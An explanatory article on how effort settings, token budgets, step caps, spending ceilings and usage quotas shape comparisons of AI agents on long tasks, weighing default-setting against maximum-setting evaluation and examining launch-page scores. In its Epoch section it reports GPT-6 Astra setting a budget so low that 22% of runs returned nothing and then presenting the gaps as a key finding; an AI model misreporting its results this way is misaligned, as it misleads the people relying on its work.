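# How effort settings, token budgets and usage quotas change comparisons between AI agents on long computer tasks

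## How an agent spends computation, and what limits it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing an action, such as a command or a click, and reading the result. Agents now work for hours without supervision in code repositories, terminals and on desktops. Companies and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with automatic checks. An agent's score depends on its model and on how much computation the model uses while it works, which researchers call test-time compute to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

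Providers and evaluators both influence how much computation an agent spends. Providers offer an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium, high or max, that changes how much a model reasons and acts. Their subscriptions also limit how much anyone can use in a few hours or a week. Evaluators cap the length, duration or cost of a run. Two agents with different scores may therefore differ in ability, in the computation each one got, or in both. Evaluators disagree about how to handle this. Some run every model at its default setting, some run every model at its highest setting, and some compare models at equal cost. Judging between these methods requires knowing how the settings and limits affect a run.

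### The agent loop

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs a harness, the software around the model that gives it tools, keeps its history and enforces limits. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as a sequence of turns. On each turn, the harness sends the model the context, which is everything the model can read at that moment. The model returns reasoning, perhaps a visible message, and usually a tool call, which is a structured request to run a command or open a file. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the context and sends it all back.

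Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, gives a small example in which a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for one file. On the first turn, the model calls a tool to run the test suite, and the harness runs it and returns three failures. On the second turn, the model reads the source file and its test file. On the third, it edits the source and runs the tests again, and they all pass. The model then writes a one-line summary with no tool call, which ends the loop. A bigger job, such as restructuring a login module, can take dozens of tool calls.

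On a desktop the loop is the same but the actions are smaller. Suppose the task is to copy last month's total from a spreadsheet into an email. The harness takes a screenshot, and the model outputs a double-click at the file's position. The harness clicks and takes another screenshot, which the model needs to determine whether the file opened or a dialog box appeared in front of it. Finding the cell, copying it, switching windows and filling in the address each take at least one more action, and most of them require a new screenshot. Work that one line of script would do in a terminal can take a dozen turns on a desktop, and every screenshot adds more data to the context.

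Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that users choose the effort level once, by intuition, and that the run then multiplies its effect across every call to the model. A chat user who picks an unsuitable level finds out after one reply, but an unsupervised run keeps using it at every step.

Nobody corrects such a run while it is under way, either. When Zeng and colleagues cut off internet access during a set of coding tasks, agents often kept retrying installations that could no longer succeed. A person supervising them would probably have stopped them after the second attempt. Runs like these can make up most of the total. On MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of open-ended tool-use tasks, about 10% of the runs in one harness accounted for 73% of all its turns.

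### What providers bill

Models read and write text in tokens, which are often only part of a word, and providers bill by the token. A model usually keeps no memory of earlier calls. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains that with each call, Anthropic's coding agent sends the standing instructions, the tool definitions, the conversation so far and any open files in a single request.

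All of that is input, which the server has to process before the model writes anything. The server can reuse earlier work when the beginning of a request exactly matches one it has recently handled. Providers charge less for the matching part (cached input) than for the rest (uncached input). On recent OpenAI models, reading a token from the cache costs a tenth of the ordinary input price, or a twentieth on some of the newest. Saving a token to the cache for 30 minutes costs 1.25 times the ordinary input price.

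Output also includes both visible text, which consists of messages and tool calls, and hidden reasoning, which the model generates before and between its actions and the provider may not show to the customer. OpenAI bills hidden reasoning as output, and it takes up room in the context window, the largest amount of text the model can handle at once. According to an answer in the forum thread *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, 3,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token reply are billed as about 3,300 output tokens.

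The cost of a run is the sum of these charges over all its model calls:

Cost = Σᵢ ( a·Uᵢ + b·Rᵢ + c·Wᵢ + d·(Vᵢ + Hᵢ) )

Here i runs over the calls, U is uncached input, R is input read from the cache, W is input written to it, V is visible output and H is hidden reasoning. The letters a, b, c and d are the prices per token. Each input token is counted only once, in U, R or W. Zeng and colleagues use the same categories, except that they combine V and H.

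Long runs are expensive mainly because the input keeps growing. Take a run that starts with a 5,000-token prompt and adds 2,000 tokens of model output and tool results per call. Call number i then processes 5,000 + 2,000(i − 1) input tokens, and n calls together process

5,000n + 1,000n(n − 1).

For 50 calls, that comes to 2.7 million input tokens. For 100 calls, it comes to 10.4 million, so doubling the number of calls nearly quadruples the input tokens.

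Caching reduces this effect but doesn't eliminate it. If every call reads the earlier context from the cache, with reads priced at a tenth of the ordinary input rate and writes at 1.25 times that rate, the 50-call run costs the same as about 390,000 ordinary input tokens and the 100-call run the same as about 1.27 million. Doubling the number of calls still more than triples the input cost. This fits the finding in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) that input tokens dominated the cost of agentic coding even with caching switched on.

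The context window limits this growth. When the conversation nears that limit, Anthropic's harness replaces the older messages with a summary, a step called compaction. Later calls then carry less input, but the rewritten text no longer matches the cache, so the provider charges the higher rates for it again. The summary may also omit instructions from early in the run.

### What an effort setting changes

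A higher effort setting increases the reasoning in each model call and also changes how the agent works. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting affects every token a Claude model generates, including tool calls. At low levels the model combines operations to make fewer tool calls, while at high levels it may make more of them and explain its plan before acting. According to Hallie, the setting also affects how many files the model reads, how much it checks its own work, and how certain it has to be before it treats the task as finished.

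Hallie writes that at low effort, Claude is more likely to ask the user for more context than to use tokens finding something out. That is reasonable in a conversation, but nobody answers in an unattended benchmark, so a run that ends in a question will probably count as a failure.

Anthropic's descriptions of effort are not entirely consistent. Its *Task budgets* says that effort controls how deeply the model reasons at each step, and that a separate control governs the total amount of work. The broader description, in which effort also affects the amount of work, seems closer to the truth for agents in general, since Sun and colleagues saw one OpenAI model make about twice as many calls at a high setting as at a low one on tasks it solved at both.

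The difference affects the bill because extra reasoning and extra calls compound. If a higher setting doubles the run above from 50 calls to 100 and raises the text added per call from 2,000 tokens to 3,000, total input rises from 2.7 million tokens to about 15.4 million, almost six times as much. Real increases can be much smaller. In the experiment behind *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), coding agents built statistical models. Median "fresh-token" use rose from 29,400 at the lowest setting to 91,600 at the highest for Anthropic's Claude Code, and from 69,600 to 170,500 for OpenAI's Codex.

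The same model weights, the numbers fixed in training, serve every effort level. The harness sends the level along with the request, and the model responds to it in a way it learned during training, much as it responds to the words of the prompt. Developers disclose only part of how they teach this. Sun and colleagues summarise what is public for five models whose weights anyone can download:

- OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow effort keywords in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the head of the context.
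- DeepSeek trained specialist models under different length penalties and context windows, then distilled them into DeepSeek-V4, which means that V4 learned to reproduce their behaviour.
- The makers of Kimi K3 penalised runs that went over a token budget set for each problem. On agent tasks the budget covered the text of tool calls as well as the reasoning.
- Thinking Machines Lab gave its model Inkling a numerical effort value during reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, and attached a cost to each token.
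- Qwen3 relies on interruption. The software that runs the model cuts its reasoning short when a thinking budget runs out.

In the simplest form of length penalty, the reward for a run is S − λT, where S is 1 for success and 0 for failure, T is the number of tokens and λ is the penalty per token. Training then favours using another 10,000 tokens only if they raise the chance of success by more than 10,000λ. That threshold is ten percentage points when λ is 0.00001 and one percentage point when λ is ten times smaller. Low effort corresponds to a high λ. This trade-off holds on average over the training problems, and Sun and colleagues point out that such training does not guarantee that a higher effort setting does better on any particular task.

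A trained setting is also supposed to adapt to the task. Hallie says that Claude generally does not inflate its usage on simple tasks at high effort, and OpenAI likewise says its models use fewer tokens on easy tasks. But Sun and colleagues found that higher settings cost more even on tasks that the lowest setting had already solved.

Sometimes the harness converts the effort setting into a token budget before calling the model. Docker's *Thinking / Reasoning*, documentation for an agent harness that works with many providers, gives a conversion table for older Claude models on Amazon's cloud and for models on the user's own machine. "Low" becomes a budget of 2,048 thinking tokens, "medium" 8,192 and "high" 16,384, while "xhigh" and "max" both become 32,768. The harness sends the word unchanged to OpenAI's reasoning models. It accepts the setting for Grok and Mistral models but never sends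 it, so an evaluator who set those models to "high" would be testing their default behavior.

### Limits from outside the model

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", so a model at low effort can still use many tokens on a hard problem. Anyone who needs a firm limit has to set it separately, and several kinds of limit are available.

| Limit | What it counts | What happens when a run reaches it |
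|---|---|---|
| Output limit per turn | Tokens generated in one model call, reasoning included | The provider cuts the response off, finished or not |
| Token budget | Tokens used on the whole task | The harness stops the run; under an advisory budget, the model tries to wrap up |
| Step cap | Turns | The harness stops the run, usually without a final answer |
| Time limit | Clock time, or the agent's working time | The harness stops the run |
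| Spending ceiling | Money | The run ends with an error, or pauses until someone raises the ceiling |
| Usage quota | Use across all tasks in a period | The provider refuses further calls until the allowance renews or the user pays for more |

**Output limits** can hurt an agent's performance in ways that are hard to see in its score. OpenAI marks a response "incomplete" when it hits the limit, which can happen while the model is still reasoning. The customer then pays for the input and the reasoning but gets no visible text, and the agent has issued no command for the harness to run. Anthropic advises allowing at least 64,000 output tokens per request at its two highest effort levels. If an evaluator raises the effort setting but not the output limit, responses are more likely to hit the limit.

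**Token budgets.** The same token budget can allow very different amounts of work, depending on whether the evaluator counts the context again each time the harness resends it. In the run described earlier, a budget of one million tokens runs out during the 30th call if it counts all input on every call. If it counts only the 2,000 new tokens per call, it lasts for about 500 calls. Anthropic's advisory budgets use the second method. In Anthropic's three-turn example, the harness sends about 20,800 input tokens, and the budget falls by 19,000, which covers the model's output and the tool results, each counted once. The two figures are close in a run that short, but after 50 calls in the earlier run, the first method would give a count 27 times as high as the second.

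It also matters whether the model can see the budget. In Anthropic's version, the model sees a running countdown and paces itself by it, though it may go over budget to finish an action already under way. If the budget is plainly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours, the model may reduce the scope of the task, stop early or decline to start. When only the harness knows the budget, the model works as if it had no limit until the run ends. The visible budget therefore tests how well the agent plans under a known constraint, while the hidden one only measures how far it had got by the cutoff.

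**Step caps.** Harnesses count steps differently as well. Anthropic's cap counts only turns that include a tool call, so a cap of two would have stopped the test-fixing example just before the edit. A run that reaches the cap returns an error instead of a final answer. Any files the agent has already changed stay changed, so the evaluator has to decide whether to grade the unfinished work. Sun and colleagues allowed 250 model calls per task on SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of repairs and additions to real code repositories. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they limited the time per task instead of the number of steps.

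Whether an agent finishes within a time limit depends on the provider's servers as well as the agent, so Sun and colleagues multiplied the Terminal-Bench time limits by three for two of their models, by five for Kimi K3 and by nine for a DeepSeek model. Docker's harness instead has a *Budget* whose time limit counts only the time the agents spend working. The user can also cap a run in money or tokens, and the harness stops a run that crosses any of these limits and reports which one it was.

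**Spending ceilings.** *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes a demonstration for developers in which an agent was given ten cents to research and write a market report. The platform checks spending between model requests, so the request that exceeded the ceiling went through and the run paused at twelve cents. By then the agent had made eleven tool calls and written nothing. Avilla raised the ceiling to five dollars, and the agent resumed and finished the report at a total cost of $1.83.

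A benchmark with the original ceiling would have recorded a failure. Under the scoring rule that Sun and colleagues followed on SWE-Bench Pro, a run that passes every test still counts as a failure if it costs more than five dollars. Reaching a limit can therefore produce a pause, an error or a score of zero, depending on how the system was designed.

A usage quota covers everything a subscriber does in a given period, whereas the other limits apply to a single run. An agent can therefore run out of quota on an easy task because earlier tasks used most of it. The run then stops partway through, and it can resume when the quota renews only if the harness saved its state. Providers also have their own rules for counting usage, so a quota does not convert directly into a number of tokens.

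### How evaluators score the runs

The simplest score is single-run success, the share of tasks an agent solves when it gets one attempt at each. It matches what a user experiences, but it is noisy, because the same model with the same settings can solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Running each task k times and averaging the results estimates the same quantity more precisely, but agent runs are so expensive that many evaluators can't afford to repeat them. Sun and colleagues made ten attempts at each problem on a mathematics test and four at each question on a science test, but for budget reasons they ran each agent task only once per effort level.

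Two other scores also use k runs. The first, usually written pass@k, counts a task as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. The second counts it as solved only if every attempt succeeds. If an agent has probability p of solving a task, and its attempts are independent, the first score equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ and the second equals pᵏ. With p at 0.7 and k at 4, they are 99% and 24%.

The averages can also hide how an agent fails, which matters to someone who wants to leave it running alone overnight. Suppose one agent solves each task 70% of the time, while another always solves half the tasks and solves the other half 40% of the time. Both have a single-run success rate of 70%. Over four runs, the first agent succeeds every time on 24% of tasks, and the second on 51%.

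Pass@k is also a way of spending computation. Four attempts at low effort may use about as much computation as one attempt at high effort, but they are a practical alternative only if the user can reliably tell which attempt worked, for example with a test suite. A pass@4 score therefore should not be treated as equivalent to another agent's single-run score.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as solving a task. Binary completion is the share of tasks that the agent finishes in full. A partial score is the average share of each task's checks that pass. On ten tasks with ten checks each, an agent that passes nine checks on every task has a partial score of 90% and a binary completion rate of zero. An agent that finishes five tasks and passes no checks on the other five scores 50% on both measures, so the two measures rank these agents in opposite orders.

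How much a limit lowers an agent's score depends on whether the scoring gives partial credit. If a step cap ends a desktop run after the agent has filled in eight of ten fields of a form, binary scoring gives it zero, the same as an agent that never opened the form. Partial scoring gives credit for the eight fields, provided the evaluator grades the state in which the run stopped.

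## The case for testing models at their default settings

If a request doesn't specify an effort setting, the model runs at the default its developer chose. Some evaluators test every model at its default, mainly because users also leave the setting unchanged.

Anthropic has some evidence that users tend to keep the default setting. In March 2026 it lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding agent, from high to medium. It then added notices at startup and an effort selector in the interface so that people would know they could raise it again. Most users stayed on medium anyway, according to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. Fortune (2026) reported that people paying for the Pro versions of Cowork, another Anthropic agent, or of the Claude desktop app could not change the default at the time, so a test at maximum effort would have measured performance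 they couldn't get.

Anthropic gave no percentage, though, and its evidence comes mostly from people using the model interactively. Someone who sets up an agent to run overnight has more reason to choose the effort level deliberately, so the argument from habit is weaker for long unattended tasks.

The developer also knows more than an outside tester about how much its customers use and where they lose patience. Hallie advises keeping the default for most tasks because it matches "what most people would want to spend on a task". Developers can also tune defaults from one version to the next. Hallie reports that, at their default settings, Claude Opus 4.8 gave better results than Opus 4.7 with about the same number of tokens. For that pair, comparing defaults comes close to comparing the models at equal computation.

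Using default settings also leaves the tester with one less decision to make. In *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) ran eight models on 21 small programming tasks in a Ruby on Rails web application, three times each. Every model had the same harness, the same step and cost limits, and its default API settings. They call this "fair by construction", since only the model changes. If each model had five effort levels, a tester who set them by hand could choose from 390,625 combinations, some of which would favour the tester's preferred model.

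Even an unbiased tester can choose the wrong setting. *The Non-Obvious Impact of Reasoning Defaults* describes an attempt to grade students' files with GPT-5 Nano, a small and now old OpenAI model, at minimal effort. The model reported that sections were missing when they were there, and sometimes passed files that lacked them. At medium effort, its default, it graded correctly and used about 3,000 more reasoning tokens. Anyone who judged the model only on the first attempt would have blamed it for errors caused by the tester's choice of setting.

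Testing at default settings is also cheap. Kryukov and Petrov's 504 runs cost $491, and covering five effort levels would have taken 2,520 runs. Ruby on Rails (2026) plans to repeat the benchmark as promising models come out. Within four days of the first report, Kryukov and Petrov had added four more models with another 252 runs.

### What the defaults are

Anthropic documents the default for each of its models. The levels for the OpenAI and open-weight models below are those Kryukov and Petrov listed in August 2026.

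| Model | Default effort on the API | Listed by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5 | High | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | Medium | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | Medium | Kryukov and Petrov |
| Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 (open weights) | Max | Kryukov and Petrov |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash (open weights) | High | Kryukov and Petrov |

They also ran Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash at its default, but their report doesn't name the level.

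These defaults range from the middle of the scale to the top. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2 default to max, while Claude Opus 5.5 has three levels above its default. The default can also change between generations of a model. Opus 5 defaults to high and Opus 5.5 to medium, so an evaluator who changes only the model's name in an old script that doesn't set the effort level will test the newer model one level lower.

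The same model can have different defaults in different products. Opus 4.7 defaults to high on the API, but Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* gives xhigh, the next level up, as the default in Claude Code. Two evaluators could both report "Opus 4.7, default effort" and have tested different settings. This complicates the claim that default testing measures what people receive. Kryukov and Petrov used API defaults with a minimal harness whose only tool was a command line, so their scores are a fair guide for someone building an agent on the API, but a looser one for a Claude Code subscriber, who gets a different harness and sometimes a different effort level.

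The API default also isn't always the setting the developer recommends for agents. Anthropic recommends starting at xhigh for coding and agentic work on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which both default to high. Sonnet 4.6 also defaults to high, but Anthropic recommends medium for most applications, including agentic coding. For Fable 5.2 and Haiku 5.5, the recommended starting level is the default. Because defaults are chosen for all uses of a model, from chat to classification, how well they suit a benchmark of long coding tasks may depend on the model.

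### A default is also a decision about price and speed

The main objection to testing at default settings is that developers don't choose defaults for quality alone. Anthropic describes its choice as a tradeoff between better output on one side and shorter waits and slower use of the subscriber's allowance on the other. It doesn't list server capacity among its reasons, but a lower default for every subscriber also reduces the load on its servers. A developer with faster servers or higher prices might choose a different balance.

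A model's capability curve plots its score against the computation it was allowed, and two models' default settings can fall at different points on their curves. Suppose two models have identical curves, solving 60% of tasks at medium effort and 70% at high. If one developer ships its model at medium and the other at high, a test at default settings will show a ten-point gap between equally capable models.

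Differences in effort settings may have affected the comparison in *Agents on Rails*. Kimi K3 solved 90% of its runs at max effort, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 84% at medium. That six-point gap is small, since Kryukov and Petrov put the noise in their scores at about five points either way. Even a much larger gap wouldn't settle which model is more capable, because effort can change scores considerably. OpenAI's cheaper Luna gained at least 13 points when they raised its effort above the default.

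A defender of default testing can accept all of this and reply that users get the same combination of model and settings. Someone who uses Sol without changing its settings gets medium effort, with the price and waiting time that come with it. If OpenAI has set the level too low for coding, its customers get worse code, and a test that corrected for this would hide a real difference between the products.

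The reply is sound for a reader choosing a product to use at its default settings, provided the evaluator also reports cost and time. Kryukov and Petrov report both. Sol took about five minutes and 52 cents per run, while Claude Opus 5 solved 92% of its runs at about $1.90 each. A default score published without cost and time leaves out the savings for which the developer gave up quality. The reply doesn't help a reader who wants to know what a model could do at a higher setting, because a default score combines the developer's choice of setting with the model's ability.

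### The Claude Code change of spring 2026

A model's default effort setting can also change while the model stays the same. When Anthropic brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February 2026, it set the default to high. Some users complained that the model used too many tokens and occasionally thought for so long that the interface seemed frozen. In Anthropic's internal tests, medium effort did slightly worse but was much faster on most tasks, and it made subscribers' usage limits last longer. On 4 March the company made medium the default for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and explained why in an in-product dialog.

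Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April, after 34 days, and called it "the wrong tradeoff". Fortune's article of 14 April described Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, as still planning to test a high default for business customers, but Anthropic's later account is the better guide to the date. By late April, Claude Code defaulted to xhigh for the new Opus 4.7 and to high for all other models.

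Anthropic traced the complaints to two other changes as well, one made while medium was the default and one made after the reversal. A bug introduced on 26 March made Claude Code keep discarding the model's earlier reasoning in any session that had once sat idle for over an hour. On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep messages short, which turned out to hurt coding. Someone who used Opus 4.6 in Claude Code that spring without changing any settings would have had the following:

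| Dates in 2026 | Default effort | Other problem Anthropic identified |
|---|---|---|
| February to 3 March | High | None |
| 4 to 25 March | Medium | None |
| 26 March to 6 April | Medium | Discarded reasoning |
| 7 to 9 April | High | Discarded reasoning |
| 10 to 15 April | High | None |
| 16 to 20 April | High | Instruction to keep messages short |

The bug probably had little effect on benchmark scores, because benchmarks usually start a fresh session for each task and don't leave it idle. The instruction lowered Opus 4.6's score by 3% on one of the evaluations Anthropic ran afterwards.

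The change of default is a harder objection to dismiss. An evaluator who followed the same written procedure to test Opus 4.6 in Claude Code in February and again in mid-March would have compared high effort with medium, and any drop in score would have looked like a decline in the model. The problem is less visible on a leaderboard. If the evaluator kept the February score for Opus 4.6 and added a rival in mid-March, the rival would have been compared with Opus at high effort, although anyone installing both products then would have got Opus at medium. The ranking would depend partly on when each model was tested.

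Anthropic changed the default only in its own products, so the change did not affect evaluators who used the API. As a result, one model had two sets of "default" results in March, each at a different effort level.

Evaluators can easily account for changes in a model's default effort level. Anthropic states that requesting the default level by name produces the same behaviour as leaving the setting out. An evaluator can therefore look up each default, set it explicitly in the request and publish it with the score, as Kryukov and Petrov did when they listed the level beside each model's name. Other people can then repeat the test at the same level after the default changes. For a product such as Claude Code, they also need the version number, because its built-in instructions can change too.

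### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Missing settings matter most when a test is meant to show how models would do in an ordinary job. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

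Epoch had run an earlier round in October, also with six models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about the same context as a new employee, and one attempt per task without human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, explain that the score is the share of criteria a model meets from the list Epoch would use to judge an employee's work, so Epoch could hand over a task only if the model scored 100%. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%.

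Neither summary gives the models' effort settings or any limit on tokens, time or money. Readers can't assume that the models ran at their defaults, though the comparison with a new employee might suggest it. The October scores show that no model was good enough under the conditions Epoch used, but they don't rule out better results at a higher setting.

One of the failures shows how an unnoticed limit can distort a result. Epoch asked GPT-6 Astra to run a pilot experiment on other models, and Astra set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. A higher effort setting might have prevented this, since Hallie recommends one when a model has skipped a check. It seems less likely to have helped with Fable 5.1's cluttered chart, which the model made after Epoch gave it many examples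 of the house style.

The ranking of the models depends on their settings even more than the overall verdict does. To interpret the October tie between Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, a reader needs to know the effort level behind each score. If both models ran at their defaults, a customer who never changes the settings could expect about the same quality of work from either. If one ran at a higher effort level, it may have tied only because it used more computation.

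## The case for testing models at their highest setting

Some evaluators want to know whether a model can do a task at all, regardless of which setting its customers use. They choose high effort settings and large token budgets because a success is more informative than a failure. Breaking into a test network without cheating shows that an agent can do it, whereas an agent that stops after two million tokens may lack the ability or may have needed three million.

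*More compute, more capability*, a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that if a model's score is still rising with more computation when the evaluation stops, the model's ceiling is somewhere above that score. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Suppose a model solves 40% of tasks with a budget of one million tokens, 50% with ten million and 60% with 100 million. Those scores show no sign of a limit near 60%. If they were 58%, 60% and 60% instead, the remaining failures would be much better evidence that the model can't do those tasks, at least with that harness.

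The case for testing at the highest setting is stronger for token budgets than for effort settings. If the model can't see its budget, a larger budget only lets the same run continue, so any run that would have succeeded within the smaller budget still succeeds. A higher effort setting changes how the model works from the first step and sometimes lowers its score, so an evaluator looking for a model's best performance has to try several effort settings.

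### Why safety testers hold this view

A safety tester has to consider what the most determined user could get out of a model. Someone trying to break into a company's network has no reason to stay at the default setting, and can pay for longer runs or repeated attempts. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for the model of that name, shows how much repeated attempts can raise scores on SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 55.9% to 68.7%.

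Large token budgets can also be cheap for an attacker. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of cybersecurity tests by AISI and the company Irregular, puts the cost of a run with a 50-million-token budget at about $10 on average and $60 at most. Even at the $60 rate, the 2.5-million-token budget that AISI used for its published trend in cyber capabilities would cost $3. A model's failure at that budget is weak evidence that it would also fail for an attacker willing to spend $50 on each attempt.

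Prices also fall while a model, or one like it, stays in use. AISI argues that abilities too expensive to use today may become accessible as the cost per token drops. If the price of a given amount of computation halved every year, an $800 run would cost $100 after three years. Newer models can also lower prices. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic priced Claude Fable 5.2 well below Fable 5.1. A tester who included only runs that users would pay for at launch could miss abilities that users can afford a year later.

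### How METR and AISI decide that a model has had enough

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, is known for estimating time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, often 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how it runs these tests. Staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a harness that suits it and fix failures unrelated to its ability. They then run the model independently six times on each task in a separate, larger set, with a limit on tokens and time. Afterwards they look for cheating and check whether the token budget was large enough.

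METR's idea of fairness differs from the one in *Agents on Rails*, where Kryukov and Petrov gave every model the same harness. METR lets the harness vary so that an unsuitable one doesn't hide what a model can do. METR has evidence that the harness matters. When METR (2026) moved from its old test software to a new system in January, it ran five models on the same tasks under both, and GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under the old one. o3's estimated time horizon was 94 minutes under the old system and 78 under the new. On a larger set of tasks, however, the two systems gave o3 almost the same result. Even when a larger token budget no longer raises a model's score, a better harness still could.

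METR's description of its procedure doesn't include the budget sizes, the effort levels or the test for a "sufficient" budget. METR publishes raw data and analysis code, but another evaluator couldn't reproduce its decision about when to stop from the description alone.

That decision matters more as tasks get longer. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), examines abilities that could speed up AI research. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). AISI estimates that agents need millions of tokens for work that takes a person an hour and billions for work that takes a week, so a budget that was generous for the old tasks could be far too small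 for the new ones.

The update also includes tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful. More computation might not have helped much, since AISI found the largest gains on tasks where agents can check their own work, for example by running code. The lower-bound argument is weaker for tasks without that kind of feedback.

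AISI uses a more explicit stopping rule. It runs a model at several budgets and looks at the hardest tasks the model can solve at each one. It aims to define "minimum informative budgets", the points beyond which a larger budget doesn't let the model solve harder tasks. An advantage of this rule is that other people can inspect the curve and disagree about whether it has flattened. But the rule is expensive, because the tester has to pay for runs beyond the point where the gains stop to confirm that they have.

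Sometimes a model solves the available tasks before it uses all the computation it is allowed. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound on the model's abilities, but the model did too well for the tasks to provide one. For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran a few tests itself during ten business days of access. Such an assessment depends partly on the settings the developer used.

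AISI had a similar problem with its cyber tasks, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded on nearly all of the longest ones even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the researchers said that removing the cap would raise success rates so much that they could no longer calculate time horizons reliably. They needed some failures to estimate where the models begin to fail, so a larger budget would have been useful only with harder tasks.

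### The settings behind launch tables

Developers tend to publish results at high or specially chosen settings when they release a model. They have a commercial reason to show its best performance. Their tables can look like comparisons under equal conditions when the conditions differ.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long desktop tasks, at roughly 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. Taken at face value, these figures mean the newer model does better work in about 47% less time.

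OpenAI states that its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort", meaning the best result across the effort levels it tried, but it doesn't name the level that produced each score. Astra and Sol may have reached their best scores at different levels, and a customer can't tell from the page which level to select.

Reporting the best of several results also raises the score slightly by chance. Suppose a model's true score is the same at five effort levels, and the measurement errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of two points. The highest of the five measurements will then be about 2.3 points too high on average. This bias is small compared with Astra's 6.9-point lead over Sol, especially since Sol's score may be inflated in the same way. But the bias is about as large as Astra's 2.4-point lead over Claude Opus 5, whose score of 70.2% OpenAI took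 from a run by the benchmark's authors.

Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on the offline part of OSWorld 2.0, which leaves out tasks that need the internet. These details appear in the table but not in the sentence announcing the result. Astra probably finished far fewer than 72.6% of the tasks in full, but OpenAI gives no binary completion rate for it. Steel.dev's leaderboard lists a separate run of GPT-5.6 Sol by Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, with a partial score of 62.7% and a binary completion rate of 27.3%.

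OpenAI ran its models in its "research environment" or through its API, and warns that the prompts and tools may differ from those in ChatGPT. It doesn't say which harness it used for the OSWorld scores. Its other speed claim is that Astra completes tasks on the Mind2Web benchmark 1.9 times as fast as Sol. That comparison combines the new model with an updated Codex harness, so only part of the gain may come from the model.

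The times are the least certain part of the comparison. They come from "latency simulations", which suggests that OpenAI calculated them instead of timing the runs. No footnote explains the method, so readers can't check the times from the launch page. One footnote mentions reported elapsed times, but it refers to the demonstration videos. The assumptions behind the simulations could matter a great deal, because OpenAI also sells a fast mode for Astra that offers up to twice the speed at twice the price. The scores are still reasonable evidence that Astra outperforms Sol on these tasks.

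Elsewhere on the page, OpenAI removed or criticised limits that might hide a model's ability. On ExploitGym, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it lifted the six-hour time limit for both models, though it says this made little difference. On a newer set of vulnerabilities, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. In a footnote, OpenAI attributes Sol's low score to the benchmark's 300-turn limit and reports that Sol scored 11.5% in a run at similar settings that hit fewer limits. Using that score reduces Astra's lead from about 7 times Sol's score to about 3.4 times.

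Other developers made different choices on OSWorld 2.0. Steel.dev records the following for some of the scores they reported:

| Model | Partial score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | Anthropic modified the tasks and the grading |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.6% | Offline tasks, best score at any effort |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.6% | Average of five runs |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 69.2% | Offline tasks, best of three runs |
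| Muse Spark 1.3 | 66.9% | Maximum effort, Meta's own harness |

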